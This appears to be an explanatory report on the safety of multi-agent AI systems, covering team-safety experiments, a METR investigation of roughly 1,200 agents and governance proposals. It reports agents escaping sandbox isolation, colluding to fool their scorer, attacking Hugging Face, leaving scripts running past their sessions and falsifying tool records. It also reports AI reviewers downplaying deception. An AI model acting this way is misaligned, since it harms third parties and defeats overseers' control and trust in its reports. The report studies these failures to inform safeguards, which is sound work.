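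Teams of one manager and eight programmers usually gave up more of the safety goal than a single agent. With Mythos Preview, the most capable model in the study, the team's program caught 59 percentage points fewer cases than the single agent's. The gap was about 35 points for Opus 4.6 and 4.7, and at most about 5 points for two other models. In a second task, recommending news without spreading misinformation, Mythos Preview had the smallest gap, at 3 points, while the other four models had gaps of 12 to 17 points. A developer who measured the gap on only one task would have badly misjudged it on the other.

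Much of the sepsis gap seems to come from diffusion of responsibility, the tendency of group members to leave a problem to somebody else. Agents in teams were less likely to run the finished program on real data or to fix it when they saw it was missing patients. Across the models, single agents caught 24 percentage points more of the cases than teams did. The difference fell to 4 points once the analysis accounted for whether any agent had tested the program, noticed the harm and tried to fix it. The link was weaker in the news task.

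Each programmer's caution was reasonable on its own. Developers train agents to stay within their instructions, and an agent that rewrites its colleagues' work without being asked can be dangerous too.

### How 1,200 agents organised themselves

In July 2026, a large group of agents formed without anyone designing it. OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents on a cybersecurity test and meant to keep them isolated from one another. About 1,200 communicated on an unsanctioned message board, and about 700 went on to attack Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. These figures come from *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) by METR, which evaluates AI systems. Two METR staff and a colleague from Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI studying the records.

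Many of the agents had tasks that were impossible because of flaws in the test. One of them found a way to leave messages in a software store that all the agents used, and posted a request for help. Within a few hours, more than 50 agents were posting, and by 13 July, five days later, the group had exchanged over 70,000 messages and files. They worked together to fool the program that scored their tasks, and they seem to have attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how that program worked.

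The agent that started the board handed its notes to a new agent with the same task and a much larger budget, which soon became the group's coordinator and began assigning work. While active, the coordinator sent roughly 10% of all assignments on the board. Other agents passed on parts of this work, and in a random sample of 30 agents, 9 had at some point received a job that originated with the coordinator.

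The agents also made rules for shared resources, with named owners and the messages HOLD and VETO. When the owner of one shared file went silent, a teammate checked how long others had waited in an earlier case, announced a countdown and took over when nobody objected. The rules didn't always work, as when another agent gave its peers about 40 seconds to veto a risky plan and then went ahead.

Some agents risked their own tasks for the others. An agent's run ended when it submitted its answer, so it could never see how the scorer treated it. Several agents left scripts that would report to the board after their runs ended, although a malfunctioning script could make the agent fail its own task. "Recruiters" looked for volunteers among agents with little budget left. METR noticed no agents trying to benefit from the others' work without contributing.

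METR thinks a lone agent of similar ability would probably not have reached some of the group's milestones, even with a very long run. But it is cautious because the group had not found a general way to fool the scorer by 13 July, and some of the group's coordination may have been a distraction. METR also relied on AI agents to read most of the records, which may have made the group look more organised than it was.

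### What testing one agent at a time would miss

Testing a single agent could have revealed part of the danger, for example by giving it an impossible task and watching how far it went to cheat. Agents often wrote that the attack was outside their task, but this rarely stopped them. When METR had an AI classify the reasons of 100 agents that joined in the busiest hour, 97 wanted information about the scorer or access to it, and only 21 mentioned helping peers or strengthening the group. Most agents had their own reason to take part, so the harm did not come only from their acting as a group.

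Rare behaviour is harder to catch by testing agents separately. Suppose one agent in 10,000 would open a channel to the others. A developer who tests 100 agents separately has a 99% chance of missing it. If the developer then launches 20,000 agents, there is an 86% chance that at least one opens a channel, and the others only have to find it to join. The numbers are invented, but the real agents behaved in much the same way. One agent started the main board, and hundreds joined.

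A lone agent also has no peers to obey or make sacrifices for, unless the testers invent some. In the July group, 533 agents had been on the board for at least four hours when the attack began, and over 90% of them quickly joined it. Testers could show one agent a fake message board and see whether it takes orders, but they would need a real group to find out what hundreds of agents can achieve by sharing results.

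Simon (2026), in *The Crowd in the Machine*, compares the agents to people in a disaster. When phone networks fail, people gather on whatever channel still works and improvise leaders and rules. Simon argues that tests of isolated models are not designed to detect when such a group forms.

The comparison is limited because about 95% of the agents ran on the same model, so a rule that seems to have spread through the crowd may be an idea that several copies had separately. METR believes this happened with the agents' personal mailboxes, which at least two of them invented independently.

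Simon's most useful point is that a group can do any one of three things without the others: coordinate well, hold accurate beliefs, or stay within its permitted bounds. The July agents coordinated fairly well, but they shared a false belief and knowingly exceeded their bounds. Within hours they had worked out the codes that counted as correct answers. They thought the scorer would also check their records for cheating, so they didn't simply submit the codes. According to METR, the scorer didn't check the records. Agents repeated the false belief to each other for days, but repetition added no evidence. Some began to sign their messages cryptographically, which let others check who had made a claim but not whether it was true.

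Simon also suggests that such groups start to act collectively when they have a pressing shared task, which the agents on Moltbook lacked. A shared task doesn't guarantee success. Simon cites a benchmark on which groups of 50 or more agents communicated actively but never solved the hardest problems. But if the suggestion is even partly right, a quiet network of agents isn't necessarily safe, because a new task could change how it behaves.

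### Rules for an economy of agents

Tomašev and colleagues treat the safety of a patchwork AGI as a problem of governing an economy, and propose four layers of protection. The first is the design of the market where agents trade services. This market would run in a sandbox, an enclosed environment whose designers define and monitor every channel to the outside. Each agent would have an identity tied to a legal owner, and a reputation that affects what it may do. Before taking on a risky job, an agent would put down a deposit and lose it if an independent overseer found that the agent had acted maliciously or negligently.

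Agents would also pay fees for the harm they cause others, so an agent that filled a shared database with text that was 95% redundant would pay a high fee for making it worse for everyone else. Circuit breakers would slow or stop activity if, for example, transactions between agents suddenly multiplied.

The second layer is a set of minimum standards for each agent, including a reliable way to shut it down. The third is monitoring by people and software, partly to spot clusters of agents whose joint ability is rising quickly. The fourth is law and regulation, including liability and insurance. Tomašev and colleagues suggest that the law could hold a collective of agents responsible as a single body, as it does a firm.

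They say the layers will be robust only if their failures are largely uncorrelated. If each of four layers misses 10% of dangerous events and the layers fail independently, one event in 10,000 gets past all four. If 5% of dangerous events exploit a weakness that all four layers share, at least one in 20 gets through, or at least 500 times as many.

The July incident shows how hard it is to build even the first layer. OpenAI's agents were in separate sandboxes, but the software store connected them. On 4 July, heavy traffic from agents caused an outage in the store. OpenAI investigated, paused some tests, and on 6 July switched to a fresh copy of the store, which erased the agents' earlier messages. By the afternoon of 8 July, agents in new runs were communicating through it again. A circuit breaker can stop this behaviour for a while, but it is likely to return if the agents, their tasks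 and the channel stay the same.

### Roles instead of virtue

Evans and colleagues propose a broader approach called "institutional alignment". The main way to align a model today is to train it on people's feedback about its answers. They compare this to a parent correcting a child, and doubt that it can work for billions of agents. They argue that human societies rely more on lasting institutions than on individual virtue. A courtroom, for example, works because the roles of judge, attorney and jury are well defined, no matter who fills them.

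AI systems could check each other in a similar way. A labour department's AI might audit a company's hiring algorithm for discrimination, while a court's AI checks risk assessments from another branch of government. People would hold some of the roles. In *From Logic Monopoly to Social Contract*, Ruan (2026) works out a more technical version in which separate bodies write the rules, do the work and judge the results, and a blockchain enforces the separation.

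Roles can make up for some bad members, but probably not when most members are bad. A court can remove a judge who takes bribes only if enough of the people around the judge are honest.

### Can copies check each other?

Human institutions also depend on motives that AI agents may not have, such as a judge's fear of disgrace or a trader's fear of ruin. An agent whose run is about to end has no career to protect, and a deposit deters it only if it cares about keeping the money. The recruiters on the message board exploited a similar lack of incentives when they looked for agents with little left to lose.

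Speed is another difference. A human auditor can usually keep up with a human accountant. *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient* (2026) warns that AI can make some actions so easy that they overwhelm systems built for human-scale input. METR had about 1,300 transcripts to read, many of them millions of tokens long. Even if they averaged only a million tokens, one person would need more than 30 years of full-time work to read them all.

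METR therefore gave most of the reading to GPT-5.6 Sol, which also accounted for about 5% of the agents in the incident. The AI reviewers often adopted the viewpoint of the agent they were reviewing. One did not make clear that an agent had acted deceptively. A second then suggested the behaviour might be less worrying than it looked, partly because the agent had approval from the message board. METR found no sign that the reviewers were lying, but this is a poor way for an auditor to reason.

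Copies of one model may therefore fail together, as when five copies of Llama debated a question and agreed on the same wrong answer. They may also cooperate too well to check one another. Separation of powers works partly because officials defend their own branch against the others, and agents that readily sacrifice themselves for their peers may not do that.

Tomašev and colleagues see advantages in building a group of agents from copies of one model. The agents may have fewer conflicts with each other, and the group may be easier to govern than a single AGI because its members interact in the open, while a single model's internal processes are opaque. A developer who fixes a flaw in the model also fixes it in every copy.

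The point about inspection has some support. METR estimates that it had records of a bit over 90% of the agents' activity on the board, along with their written reasoning. But agents had falsified tool records in about 7% of the transcripts, mostly in small and obvious tests, so investigators can't assume such records will stay reliable.

The point about alignment is weaker, because agents that agree with each other don't necessarily agree with people. The July agents mostly shared the wrong goal. When agents are copies of one model, getting that model right matters more. A different model should make a better auditor than another copy, although agents running on both of the July group's models took part.

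### What researchers have tested

Researchers have tested only a few of these safeguards. Tomašev and colleagues say many of their measures are not yet fully developed in practice. Evans and colleagues report no experiments, and Ruan illustrates the blockchain scheme with a hypothetical financial settlement.

*Artificial Organisations* (Waites, 2026) describes a small document-writing system in which agents had access to different information and one of them verified the drafts. The verifier found fabricated content in 52% of drafts, so it was useful, but this figure doesn't measure how much fabrication it missed. When the task was impossible without inventing material, the system moved towards refusing honestly and suggesting alternatives.

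Srinivasan and colleagues ran the most informative test. They changed how their teams worked and measured how many more sepsis cases the resulting programs caught, averaged over five Claude models:

| Change to the team | Gain over the ordinary team |
|---|---|
| Group chat for all agents | 12.5 points (could be chance) |
| Written safety document | 15 points |
| One agent in charge of safety | 26 points |
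| Safety document and safety lead | 32 points |
| Single agent instead of a team | 24 points |

Having agents review each other's work did not reliably help, even when the reviewers were told to look for safety problems. Unlike a reviewer, the safety lead was responsible for the whole program and could change any file. In the news task, the document and the lead together brought most models to within a few points of a single agent's score.

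These results support a narrower version of institutional alignment, in which a role can improve a team's behaviour only if it comes with responsibility for the final result and the power to change that result. So far the evidence covers only Claude models working for a shared employer, not agents that compete in a market.

The safety lead was also a copy of the same model as its teammates, which addresses part of the worry about copies. The team had been able to find the problem all along, but no member had the job of looking for it. A lead is much less likely to help when the agents know something is wrong and do it anyway. The July group had coordinators who could see the whole project, and several of them directed the attack.
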